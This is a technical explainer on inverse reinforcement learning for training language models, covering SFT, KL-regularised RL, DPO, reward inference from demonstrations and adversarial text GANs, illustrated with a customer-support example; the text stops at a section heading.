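# Inverse reinforcement learning for training language models

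## What reward inference means for a language model

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, usually an expert's. Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) starts with a reward, a number that scores what an agent does, and searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL instead searches for a reward under which the observed behaviour is close to the best available. Ng and Russell posed the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and researchers have applied IRL to large language models since about 2023. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) surveys that work and uses the term broadly enough to include methods that infer a reward from human preferences. In the narrower sense, where IRL is an alternative to plain imitation, it infers the reward from demonstrations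 alone.

Suppose a software company has kept 5,000 replies that its best support staff wrote to customers' questions. Each question and its reply form a demonstration, which is a prompt paired with one response that the company treats as expert work. A demonstration includes no rating and no rejected alternative. The company wants a model that answers new questions as well as its staff do. It could train the model to imitate the replies. With IRL, it would first infer a reward that explains how the staff write, then train the model on that reward.

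### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. RL theory describes step-by-step choice of this kind as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. For text, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition merely appends that token. In Sun and van der Schaar's example the state "The color of the sky" becomes "The color of the sky is" once the model picks "is", and the next action, "blue", completes the sentence. Generation stops when the model picks a special end-of-sequence token or runs out of room. The model itself is the policy, written $\pi$: the rule that gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to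 a prompt $x$:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

This process is more convenient to work with than driving or robotics because the transition is deterministic and known. The company can have the model write as many practice replies as it likes without showing them to customers. But the process has no reward, so appending tokens produces a reply without indicating whether it is any good.

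When a reward does exist, it usually comes once, at the end of the response. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the usual form, in which every token gets zero reward except the end-of-sequence token, which gets the score of the finished response. One can then treat the whole response as a single action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out that the standard practice is to learn a reward for whole responses but then optimise the policy token by token. The optimiser therefore has to determine which of several hundred tokens contributed to the score.

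### Imitation by likelihood

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the ordinary way to use demonstrations. Starting from a pretrained model, it adjusts the parameters to make the expert's tokens as likely as possible:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{demonstrations}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big].$$

Roboticists call the same procedure behaviour cloning. They use supervised learning to train the learner to predict what an expert did in each state the expert visited. Here the states are the staff's partial replies, and the actions are the tokens they wrote next.

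Cloning has the known weakness that the model trains only on continuing text the staff wrote, but in use it continues its own. An early mistake puts it in a state that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another. Sun and van der Schaar restate a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues that quantifies this. If the learner errs at rate $\epsilon$ on the expert's states, the best guarantee on its total errors over $T$ steps grows as $T^2\epsilon$. If it trains on the states it reaches itself, and an expert labels them, the guarantee improves to $T\epsilon$. For a 200-token reply and an error rate of one in a thousand, those terms are 40 and 0.2.

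These are worst-case bounds, and they apply only loosely to text. In the theorem, any departure from the expert's action is an "error", but a support reply can differ from the staff's wording at every second token and still be good. The quadratic term is a reason to train a model on text it generates, but it doesn't show that SFT does badly.

### Training on a reward

Even if the company had a reward $r(x,y)$ for replies, it would be a mistake to maximise that reward alone. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or texts if several tie. This happens even when the reward is perfectly accurate. A model that has collapsed in this way no longer carries any measure of its own uncertainty, which is a loss even for a support desk that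 might seem to need only the best reply.

Practitioners therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after SFT. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

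This objective, KL-regularised RL, has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward, with $Z(x)$ making the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of the proof, which rewrites the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$.

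Suppose the reference model gives three possible replies probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. With $\beta=0.5$, it gives them 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. A real model has far too many possible replies to sum over them and find $Z(x)$, so developers use RL to approach the optimal policy instead of computing it.

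The formula is indifferent to where the reward comes from. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, the same objective covers training on human preferences and training on a verifier, an automatic check such as a known numerical answer. No verifier can tell a helpful support reply from a poor one. The established substitute is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two responses to one prompt and mark the better, and developers fit a reward model to these preference pairs. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ depend only on the gap between their rewards, with $\sigma$ the logistic function:

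$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) solved the optimum above for the reward, which gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so they could train the policy directly on preference pairs, with the log-ratio serving as an implicit reward.

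*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm for the RL step. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, 64 in the original work, and makes each response more or less likely according to how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Unlike the older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), it doesn't need a second network to predict rewards, but it usually takes many more samples per prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

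### From behaviour back to a reward

The support company has neither preference pairs nor a verifier, so it must infer its reward from the staff's replies. This is difficult because too many rewards are consistent with those replies. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because it makes all behaviour optimal, including the staff's.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the remedy on which much later work builds. They described each path an agent might take by a list of features, and assumed a reward that is a weighted sum of them. Many distributions over paths reproduce the expert's average features. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that adds no further preference beyond matching those averages. In a deterministic process like text, it has the form

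$$P(\text{path})=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(\text{reward}(\text{path})\big),$$

so that paths with equal rewards are equally likely and better paths are exponentially more likely. This also leaves room for experts who are less than perfect. Fitting the weights is then a matter of maximum likelihood, and the gradient is simply the expert's average features minus the learner's.

Their test used more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On held-out trips, the model's predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took. The figure was 77.7% for the best rival IRL method and 72.4% when drivers were assumed to take the fastest route. Inferring a reward instead of assuming one therefore improved predictions much more than the choice of IRL method did.

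The formula for paths is nearly the optimum of KL-regularised RL, but it lacks the reference model. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that, for paths of equal length, a more general method reduces to maximum-entropy IRL when its baseline policy is uniform. We can apply this method to text by using a pretrained language model as the baseline instead. We then assume that the staff's replies are draws from $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$ and look for the reward that makes the 5,000 replies most probable.

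In practice, this is a loop in which the current policy writes replies to the same questions, the reward is updated, and the policy trains on the new reward. Each update raises the reward for features more common in the staff's replies and lowers it for features more common in the policy's. If the staff name the customer's software version in 80% of replies and the policy does so in 30%, the weight on naming the version increases until the rates match. Under some conditions the loop reduces to SFT, so it is worth the extra work only if it produces a better policy than SFT would.

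The adversarial form replaces hand-chosen features with a critic, a model that sees a reply and estimates the probability $D$ that it came from the staff and not from the policy. The critic trains to tell the two apart while the policy trains to fool it, usually on the reward

$$r(x,y)=\log D(x,y)-\log\big(1-D(x,y)\big).$$

For an ideal critic, this reward equals the log of the ratio between the staff's probability of writing the reply and the policy's. If the policy matches the staff exactly, the critic outputs one half for every reply, and the reward is zero everywhere. Such a critic is useful for training the policy, but its last version may be a poor guide to what makes a reply good. Researchers had tried critics on text generators before large pretrained models existed, and the results were worse than with maximum likelihood.

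### Covering and seeking modes

SFT and critic-based training both move the policy's distribution of replies towards the staff's, but they measure the distance differently. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, which averages over the expert's responses. It heavily penalises a policy for missing something the expert does, so training on it is mode-covering. The critic's reward above corresponds to the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's responses and heavily penalises those the expert hardly ever gives, so training on it is mode-seeking.

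Suppose the staff answer billing complaints by either offering a refund or explaining the charge, and almost never write a muddled mix of the two. The following comparison is between two imperfect policies.

| | Staff | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 49.5% | 33.3% | 98% |
| Explanation | 49.5% | 33.3% | 1% |
| Muddle | 1% | 33.3% | 1% |
| Forward KL from staff | | 0.36 | 1.59 |
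| Reverse KL from staff | | 0.91 | 0.63 |

The broad policy imitates the staff much better as measured by forward KL, although a third of its replies are muddled. The narrow policy does better on reverse KL, although it has almost lost the ability to explain a charge. A policy that could copy the staff exactly would bring both measures to zero, so the choice between them only matters when the model or the data fall short, as they generally do. Sun concludes that SFT-type objectives suit closed-ended tasks better. Mode-seeking is more natural to try on a support desk, where several quite different replies may be good, provided that losing some of the staff's range does no harm.

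KL-regularised RL has the same tendency whatever its reward, because it minimises a reverse KL divergence to its own target $\pi^*$, as Korbak and colleagues show. Some of the change after training on an inferred reward may therefore come from the divergence being minimised rather than the reward's content.

### Choices for the practitioner

The company could still decide to buy preference labels. In a tutorial on the subject, van der Schaar and Sun list mathematical reasoning, binary feedback, preferences and demonstrations as data for building reward models, and their survey makes the usual case for preferences, that people find it easier to pick the better of two replies than to write a good one. Sun had argued nearly the opposite in 2024, on the grounds that preference labels are noisy, the Bradley–Terry assumptions may rarely hold, and privacy rules can prevent a firm from showing customers'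 messages to outside annotators. The company's staff already write replies all day, so the ease of labeling is a much weaker reason for it to buy preferences, but the privacy objection still applies in full.

A separate reward model is one more network to train and store, but it can score any text, including another model's. An implicit reward needs no extra network, though it requires access to the probabilities of both the policy and its reference. The evidence on performance comes mainly from preference training. Sun and van der Schaar report that PPO with an explicit reward model can beat DPO when tuned well, and that DPO is more stable.

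Offline training, which uses only the 5,000 replies, is simple and takes little compute. On-policy training also uses text that the current model generates, and so addresses the drift into unfamiliar states. In early 2024, *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, whose answers a program could check. One sampled the solutions once from the starting model, and the other sampled them continually from the current model. The two did about equally well at first, but continual sampling later did clearly better. The 2025 survey reports a similar advantage for preference data, where repeating DPO on fresh samples made learning more efficient. With demonstrations alone, an inferred reward has to score the on-policy text, so the quality of that reward limits how useful the text is.

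How good the reward must be depends on how the company will use it. If the company uses it only to train one policy and then discards it, the reward only has to be right about that policy's mistakes. If the company uses it to pick the best of several drafts before a customer sees any, it has to rank new text correctly for as long as the service runs. If managers hope to learn from it what their best staff care about, they need a reason to prefer it to the many other rewards that would explain the same 5,000 replies.

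## When supervised fine-tuning already infers a reward

Before the support company builds a reward model, it should check whether training on an inferred reward could produce a different policy from SFT. For some kinds of reward, fitting the reward to the staff's replies and then training on it takes more work than SFT and produces the same policy. The proof is short, and its assumptions show where reward inference might help.

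### The likelihood of the demonstrations under a reward

Take a reward $r_\phi$ with adjustable parameters $\phi$. As before, the optimal policy for it under KL-regularised RL is $\pi_\phi=\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_\phi/\beta)/Z_\phi$. Each setting of $\phi$ therefore gives every staff reply a probability, and the obvious way to fit the reward is to make those replies as probable as possible. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, write this as a problem with two levels. The outer level maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, and the inner level finds the best policy for the current reward. Substituting the formula above for that policy gives

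$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{demonstrations}}\Big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\tfrac{1}{\beta}r_\phi(x,y)-\log Z_\phi(x)\Big].$$

The reference model's term doesn't depend on $\phi$. The reward term grows as the staff's replies score higher, and $\log Z_\phi$ stops the reward from rising for every reply at once. Since $Z_\phi$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_\phi/\beta)$ over all replies, differentiating its logarithm gives an average over the optimal policy's own replies:

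$$\nabla_\phi\log Z_\phi(x)=\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big].$$

The gradient of the likelihood is then

$$\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{staff}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y')\big]\Big).$$

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) prove both steps in *Escaping the Verifier* and use the result to build a training method for reasoning models. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the expert's average features minus the learner's, which is the rule Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes.

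Nobody has samples from the exactly optimal policy, so in practice the current policy stands in for it, and training alternates between reward and policy. Li and colleagues justify the alternation by showing that the two-level problem is equivalent to

$$\max_\phi\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{r_\phi(x,y)-r_\phi(x,\tilde y)}{\beta}\Big]+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $y$ comes from the staff and $\tilde y$ from the policy. The best $\pi$ for a fixed reward brings the terms that involve the policy to exactly $-\log Z_\phi$, so this is the same likelihood again. It spares the developer both the sum over all replies and the second derivatives that two-level problems normally require.

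### Rewards that lead back to SFT

Suppose the reward can take any value for any reply. The parameters are then the values themselves, and for a given prompt the derivative with respect to one reply's value is the staff's frequency for that reply minus the policy's, divided by $\beta$. It reaches zero for every reply only when the policy reproduces the staff's frequencies $p_E$. SFT on an unrestricted policy also ends there. The reward that achieves this is

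$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ can be anything that depends only on the prompt, because $Z$ absorbs it.

Real networks can't represent every possible reward, so this result is an idealisation. The log-ratio reward familiar from DPO gives a stronger one. Write $r_\theta=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some language model $\pi_\theta$. Inside $Z$ the reference probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of $\pi_\theta$ over all replies, which is one. The likelihood becomes

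$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

the SFT objective term for term. This holds for any network, any $\beta$ and any number of demonstrations. The policy's own replies contribute nothing on average, since $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$ is the gradient of a sum that always equals one. In a finite batch they contribute noise.

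*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which treats each demonstration as the winner against a reply from the current model. If the loss is linear in the difference between the demonstration's reward and the reply's, the expected update is identical to SFT's, even though SPIN also uses bad examples. The theorem doesn't cover versions of SPIN with a nonlinear loss, which can behave differently.

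### A worked example

Suppose a question has three possible answers, and set $\beta=1$. The reference model and the staff differ in how often they give each one.

| | Answer one | Answer two | Answer three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Demonstrations | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Unrestricted reward | −0.92 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Resulting policy | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| One-feature reward | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
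| Resulting policy | 0.286 | 0.6 | 0.114 |

An answer's unrestricted reward is the log of the ratio of its demonstration frequency to its reference probability, so answer one gets $\log(0.2/0.5)$. Multiplying each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its reward gives exactly the staff's frequencies. SFT would have given the same policy without computing any reward. Changing $\beta$ rescales the rewards but does not change the policy.

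Now suppose the reward has only one feature, which marks answer two, perhaps because only that answer names the customer's software version. Training starts with the feature's weight $w$ at zero, when the feature appears in 60% of the staff's answers and 30% of the policy's. The weight rises until the two rates match, which requires $0.3e^w/(0.7+0.3e^w)=0.6$. This gives $e^w=3.5$ and a weight of $\log 3.5$, about 1.25. Answers one and three get the same reward, so they keep the reference model's ratio of five to two.

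The restricted reward fits the demonstrations worse, with the average log-likelihood per answer falling from −0.95 to −0.99. If the frequencies come from thousands of replies, the staff do give answers one and three equally often, and the restriction discards that information. If they come from five replies, one of which gave answer one and one answer three, they are weak evidence against the reference model's ratio, and the restricted policy may well be closer to what the staff would do over a year. When the data are inconclusive, the restriction determines which of the reference model's tendencies the policy keeps, but it adds no information about the staff.

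Li and colleagues give a more extreme case as an argument for IRL. The reference model is uniform over three answers, and the dataset contains a single demonstration. SFT moves all the probability to the demonstrated answer. If the reward must lie between 0 and $R$, the IRL policy gives that answer $e^{R/\beta}/(2+e^{R/\beta})$, which is 0.58 when $R=\beta$, and splits the rest between the other two. This difference comes entirely from the cap on the reward. At $R=5\beta$ the demonstrated answer already gets 0.99, and without a cap the IRL policy approaches SFT's.

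### What breaks the equivalence

A simple reward therefore helps only when data is limited. With unlimited demonstrations, a flexible enough policy would learn through SFT how often the staff give each reply, and a simple reward could at best match it. With 5,000 demonstrations spread over 5,000 different questions, the company has only one reply to each question and has to rely on some assumption for nearly everything about the other acceptable replies.

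Hidden reasoning is a different kind of obstacle. Many models now write a chain of thought $z$ before the answer $a$, but a demonstration usually contains only the answer. The likelihood of that answer to a question $q$ is

$$\pi(a\mid q)=\sum_z\pi(a,z\mid q),$$

a sum over every chain of thought that could have led there, which no one can compute. Ordinary SFT avoids it by training the model to answer without reasoning. An inferred reward avoids it in another way, by scoring only the question and the answer. The policy samples a chain of thought and an answer, and RL reinforces the chains that end in answers the reward favours. As Cai and colleagues present it, the aim is still maximum likelihood, and the reward is a practical way to approach it.

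They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine four integers to make 24, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. SFT on the bare answers reached 40.7% accuracy, their inverse method 54.4%, and RL with a true verifier 57.7%. To fill in the missing reasoning, they also had the base model write a rationale for each expert answer, then ran SFT on the rationale and answer together. This reached only 12.5%, far below SFT on the bare answers.

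The states that the model visits are a less clear-cut exception. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) split one measure of distance between expert and policy into a likelihood term and a term for how closely the policy's visits to states match the expert's. (Their method adds a penalty to SFT and reduces to SFT when the penalty's weight is zero.) For text, SFT already mostly covers the state term, because the probability of reaching a state is the product of the earlier token probabilities. Matching the expert's states therefore means raising the likelihood of those earlier tokens again.

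Sun calculates that token $k$ of a $K$-token reply gets weight $(K-k)/K$, so in a 200-token reply the 50th token counts three times as much as the 150th. These weights might change what a limited model learns, but a policy that matches the staff everywhere is still optimal. To do more than reweight the same dataset, training has to score text the policy wrote, using a reward other than the policy's own log-ratio.

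The derivation fails when the environment responds to the model. The formula for $\pi_\phi$ multiplies the probability of a whole sequence by the exponential of its reward, which is possible when the model writes every token, but not when a customer writes some of them. If the bot asks customers to restart the program, some will and some won't. Reweighting whole conversations by reward would make customers more likely to comply, but a policy can only change what the bot writes. The optimal policy therefore has to weigh each message by what is likely to follow it. SFT is still easy to run on such conversations, because the customer's part of the likelihood doesn't depend on the model's parameters. But the developer can no longer generate practice conversations with the model alone, since they need a customer or a simulation of one.

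### When judging is easier than generating

Swamy and colleagues ask why RL helps if likelihood training is so often equivalent to it. They study preference pairs, where the question is sharper because a reward model trained on the pairs can't contain more information about human preferences than the pairs do. Text sampled from the policy can't add any either, since the same reward model labels it. They prove that fitting a reward and then optimising it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly, if the optimisation is exact and reward models and policies can express the same functions. In practice, though, fitting a reward first usually does better.

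Their experiments try to isolate the reason. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using DPO as the optimiser throughout. The offline version trained on human preference pairs. For the online version, they trained a separate reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model. They then sampled 25 summaries of each post and paired the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they cut the human data. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels.

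Several explanations for the advantage fit the results poorly. If extra samples made optimisation easier, nearly tripling the training set with new prompts should have helped, but it barely did. If reward models were better at using varied data, the advantage should have disappeared when all the training pairs came from a single model, but it didn't. Both versions used the same regulariser, so a weaker tie to the reference model can't explain the whole gap. Separate reward models ranked unfamiliar summaries better than implicit rewards did, but they also did better on held-out pairs of the familiar kind, and that difference still needed an explanation.

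The explanation that survived is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. Ng and Russell made a similar case for IRL in 2000, arguing that a reward can be simpler than the behaviour it produces. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. A learner can work out what counts as success from some paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, preferred to everything else, but learning how to succeed directly requires knowing which way to turn in every cell. If training finds simple functions from fewer examples, it will find a decent reward before it finds a decent policy. RL then has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that, when those policies and rewards can represent each other exactly, the result equals maximum likelihood over this smaller set of policies. The one-feature reward for the three answers is a small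 example, since it has one weight to fit, while an unrestricted policy has two free probabilities.

A log-ratio reward doesn't have this advantage. To give a token the right probability, a model has to anticipate how the rest of the reply could go, which is most of the difficulty of writing it. Learning the log-ratio is as hard as learning to write, because a policy can be converted into a log-ratio just by taking a logarithm, while getting a policy from a reward takes RL. In the experiments, accuracy on held-out pairs fell when the reward had to be a sum of token log-probabilities, and fell further when it also included the reference model.

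The hypothesis also predicts when online training should fail to help, and Swamy and colleagues tested it on two tasks:

- They cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as judging. Online training then improved the win rate by about one point at most.
- They replaced human judgement with ROUGE-L, a score for how much of a human-written reference summary reappears in order. A reward model can only predict that score if it knows the reference summary, and anything that knows the summary could simply write it out. Online training gave no improvement here, although a further pass of offline DPO gave a slight one, so the score still had room to rise.

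They deserve credit for looking for cases where their favoured method should gain nothing, but both results have other possible explanations. A reward model without access to the reference summary of a new post will rank summaries of that post poorly, so the ROUGE-L result may only confirm that online training needs an accurate reward. With two-word summaries sampled at a low temperature, many of the 25 candidates may have been identical, leaving little to rank. A much smaller reward model chose the best summary about as well as a full-sized one, which is more direct evidence that judging is easy on this task.

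These results all come from preference pairs and one summarisation dataset, on models that were small and dated even in 2025. Swamy and colleagues say the argument also applies to demonstrations, but their experiments don't test that.

Cai and colleagues use demonstrations, and their results fit the hypothesis only partly. Countdown fits well because checking that an expression equals 24 is much easier than finding one. But they also trained on DeepMath, a set of math problems where, they say, checking an answer often means solving the problem. If easy judging were the only source of gains, their method should have improved little on SFT there, yet with a 7-billion-parameter model it scored 57.5% and SFT scored 42.3%. Some of that difference must come from hidden reasoning, which the SFT model wasn't trained to do, but the method also scored 8.2 points higher than the best verifier-free method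 that did reason. Seeing the expert's answer next to the policy's also helped the critic, since comparing two answers can be much easier than checking one from scratch.

For the support company, some qualities of a reply are probably easier to judge than others. A critic could learn from a modest number of replies that the staff name the software version and ask for a log file before suggesting a fix. But judging whether the fix is correct may take as much technical knowledge as writing it, so the argument for a separate reward is much weaker for that quality.

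### Compounding errors

The other common argument for going beyond SFT is that small mistakes accumulate. Suppose a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it is still in states the expert visited, and that after its first error it can err at every remaining step. A first error at step $t$ of $T$ can then lead to $T-t$ more. Summing $\epsilon(T-t)$ over all the steps gives about $\epsilon T^2/2$, which is where the quadratic bound for behaviour cloning comes from. The bound depends on the assumption that the learner doesn't return to the expert's path after leaving it, which is reasonable for a car that has drifted towards a ditch.

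Researchers disagree about whether this concern is reasonable for text. Wulfmeier and colleagues carry it over from robotics, expect the problem to grow with the length of the sequence, and list fixing it as one aim of IRL. Swamy and colleagues doubt that the standard argument applies. Practice usually helps a learner because it sees its mistakes and learns to recover from them, but a language model can't delete a token it has written unless its developers give it a way to backtrack.

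The disagreement depends on what recovery means. A model that names the wrong software version in a support reply can't remove the sentence, but it can correct it in the next one. The staff's finished replies contain no such corrections, so SFT gives the model no examples to copy, but a model that trains on its own replies could learn to make them. A reply that contains a mistake and a correction is still worse than one without the mistake. Recovery has much less of a downside in a hidden chain of thought, where the customer never sees the failed attempt. Cai and colleagues found that their Countdown model learned to try a combination, note that the total was too high and go back. Its accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 reasoning tokens to 61.3% with 4,096, while the SFT model stayed at 40.7% at every token limit. This shows the value of searching and backtracking, but it isn't a clean measurement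 of compounding errors, because the SFT model had never learned to reason at length.

SFT minimises the forward KL divergence between the staff's replies and the policy's, rather than directly minimising the mismatched actions that the quadratic bound counts. This divergence is the sum of the average divergences at each token. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, if the total is $\delta$, then the policy's average on any quality score between 0 and 1 is within $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ of the staff's. With a divergence of 0.0001 per token over 200 tokens, the total is 0.02 and the policy's average quality is within 0.1 of the staff's. For a fixed divergence per token, this limit grows with the square root of the length, not its square. The limit is of little use at realistic error levels, since at 0.01 per token over the same length it is already 1, which guarantees nothing.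 But it does mean that training on the staff's text alone doesn't have to lead to quadratic growth.

IRL also doesn't inherit the better, linear guarantee. Sun and van der Schaar note that this guarantee needs an expert available during training, and the support company's staff aren't available to correct thousands of half-written replies. IRL uses an inferred reward instead, which may be wrong about those replies because they are unlike anything the staff wrote.

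For a single reply of ordinary length, compounding errors are at most a weak reason to prefer IRL. The argument is much stronger when the bot holds a conversation or operates software. A customer who follows a wrong instruction comes back with a new problem that no demonstration covers, and the bot has to respond to it. Swamy and colleagues also predict that online training will have a larger advantage in multi-turn and agentic tasks, but they don't test this, and their reason is different. They expect planning over many steps to widen the gap between judging and generating.

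## Why adversarial text generators lost to maximum likelihood before large pretrained models

The support company could train its policy against a critic. Researchers tried this on text from 2016 onwards with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which had already worked well on images. Their generators were mostly small recurrent networks trained only on the dataset, and most wrote single sentences without a prompt. With few exceptions, they did worse than similar networks trained by maximum likelihood, the objective used in SFT. Those networks are obsolete, but training a language model against a critic today uses the same loop and can fail in the same ways.

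### SeqGAN

An image generator learns from gradients that pass from the critic back through the image. If a slightly brighter pixel would raise the critic's score, the generator can learn to produce one. But a text generator samples each token from a fixed vocabulary, and a token can't be changed slightly, so the gradient can't pass back through the sample to the generator.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, got around this with RL. They treated the generator as a policy and used the critic's probability $D$ that a finished sequence was real as the reward. The policy gradient needs the value of the reward but not its derivative with respect to the text:

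$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t Q(y_{<t},y_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $Q$ is the expected reward after choosing token $y_t$. The critic could only score complete sequences, so Yu and colleagues estimated $Q$ with rollouts. They had the current policy finish the sequence several times from that token onwards, then averaged the critic's scores. Before this, they had trained the policy by maximum likelihood until it converged, then trained the critic on the policy's output.

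"SeqGAN: Sequence Generative Adversarial Nets with Policy Gradient" compared an adversarially trained generator, SeqGAN, with a model trained by maximum likelihood. In the main test, a randomly initialised network, the "oracle", generated 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens as training data. Each model's score was the average negative log-likelihood of its output under the oracle, where lower is better. SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the likelihood model 9.04. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry also judged whether poems were by humans or machines. They attributed 54% of SeqGAN's poems to humans, compared with 42% for the likelihood model and 60% for real poems.

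### Noisy rewards, strong critics and collapse

RL gets past the blocked gradient, but its updates are much noisier. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, restate an identity that helps to explain why. If the reward is the exact ratio of the expert's probability to the policy's, the policy gradient equals the likelihood gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{p_E(y)}{\pi(y)}\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

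The two sides agree on average, but likelihood training takes its examples from the data, while the policy has to sample good text itself. Suppose only one in 1,000 of its samples is something the staff might have written. That sample gets a reward of about 1,000, and the other 999 get about zero. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues conjecture that a learned critic may do better by giving partial credit to near misses.

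Scoring only finished sequences adds more noise. Rollouts reduce this noise but require much more computation. With 16 rollouts per token, a single 200-token support reply would need about 3,200 completions.

The critic can also become too strong too early. When Yu and colleagues stopped likelihood pretraining after 20 epochs, far short of convergence, SeqGAN improved slowly and erratically. The policy was writing almost at random, so the critic could easily reject all of its text, and nearly every token got the same low reward. When they instead updated the policy many times between critic updates, the critic became outdated and its scores became misleading. A company training against a critic should therefore check that the scores still separate better replies from worse ones. GRPO can hide the problem because dividing by the group's standard deviation turns meaningless differences between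 near-zero scores into full-sized updates.

SeqGAN's objective leads to mode collapse because it has no KL penalty. The best policy against a fixed critic produces only the text that critic scores highest. Once the critic learns to reject that text, the policy can switch to the new top-scoring text without ever covering the data. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) tracked a generator's entropy and saw it drop sharply as soon as adversarial training began. They also found most of the official GAN implementations so prone to collapse that the published results were hard to reproduce.

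### Text generation as IRL

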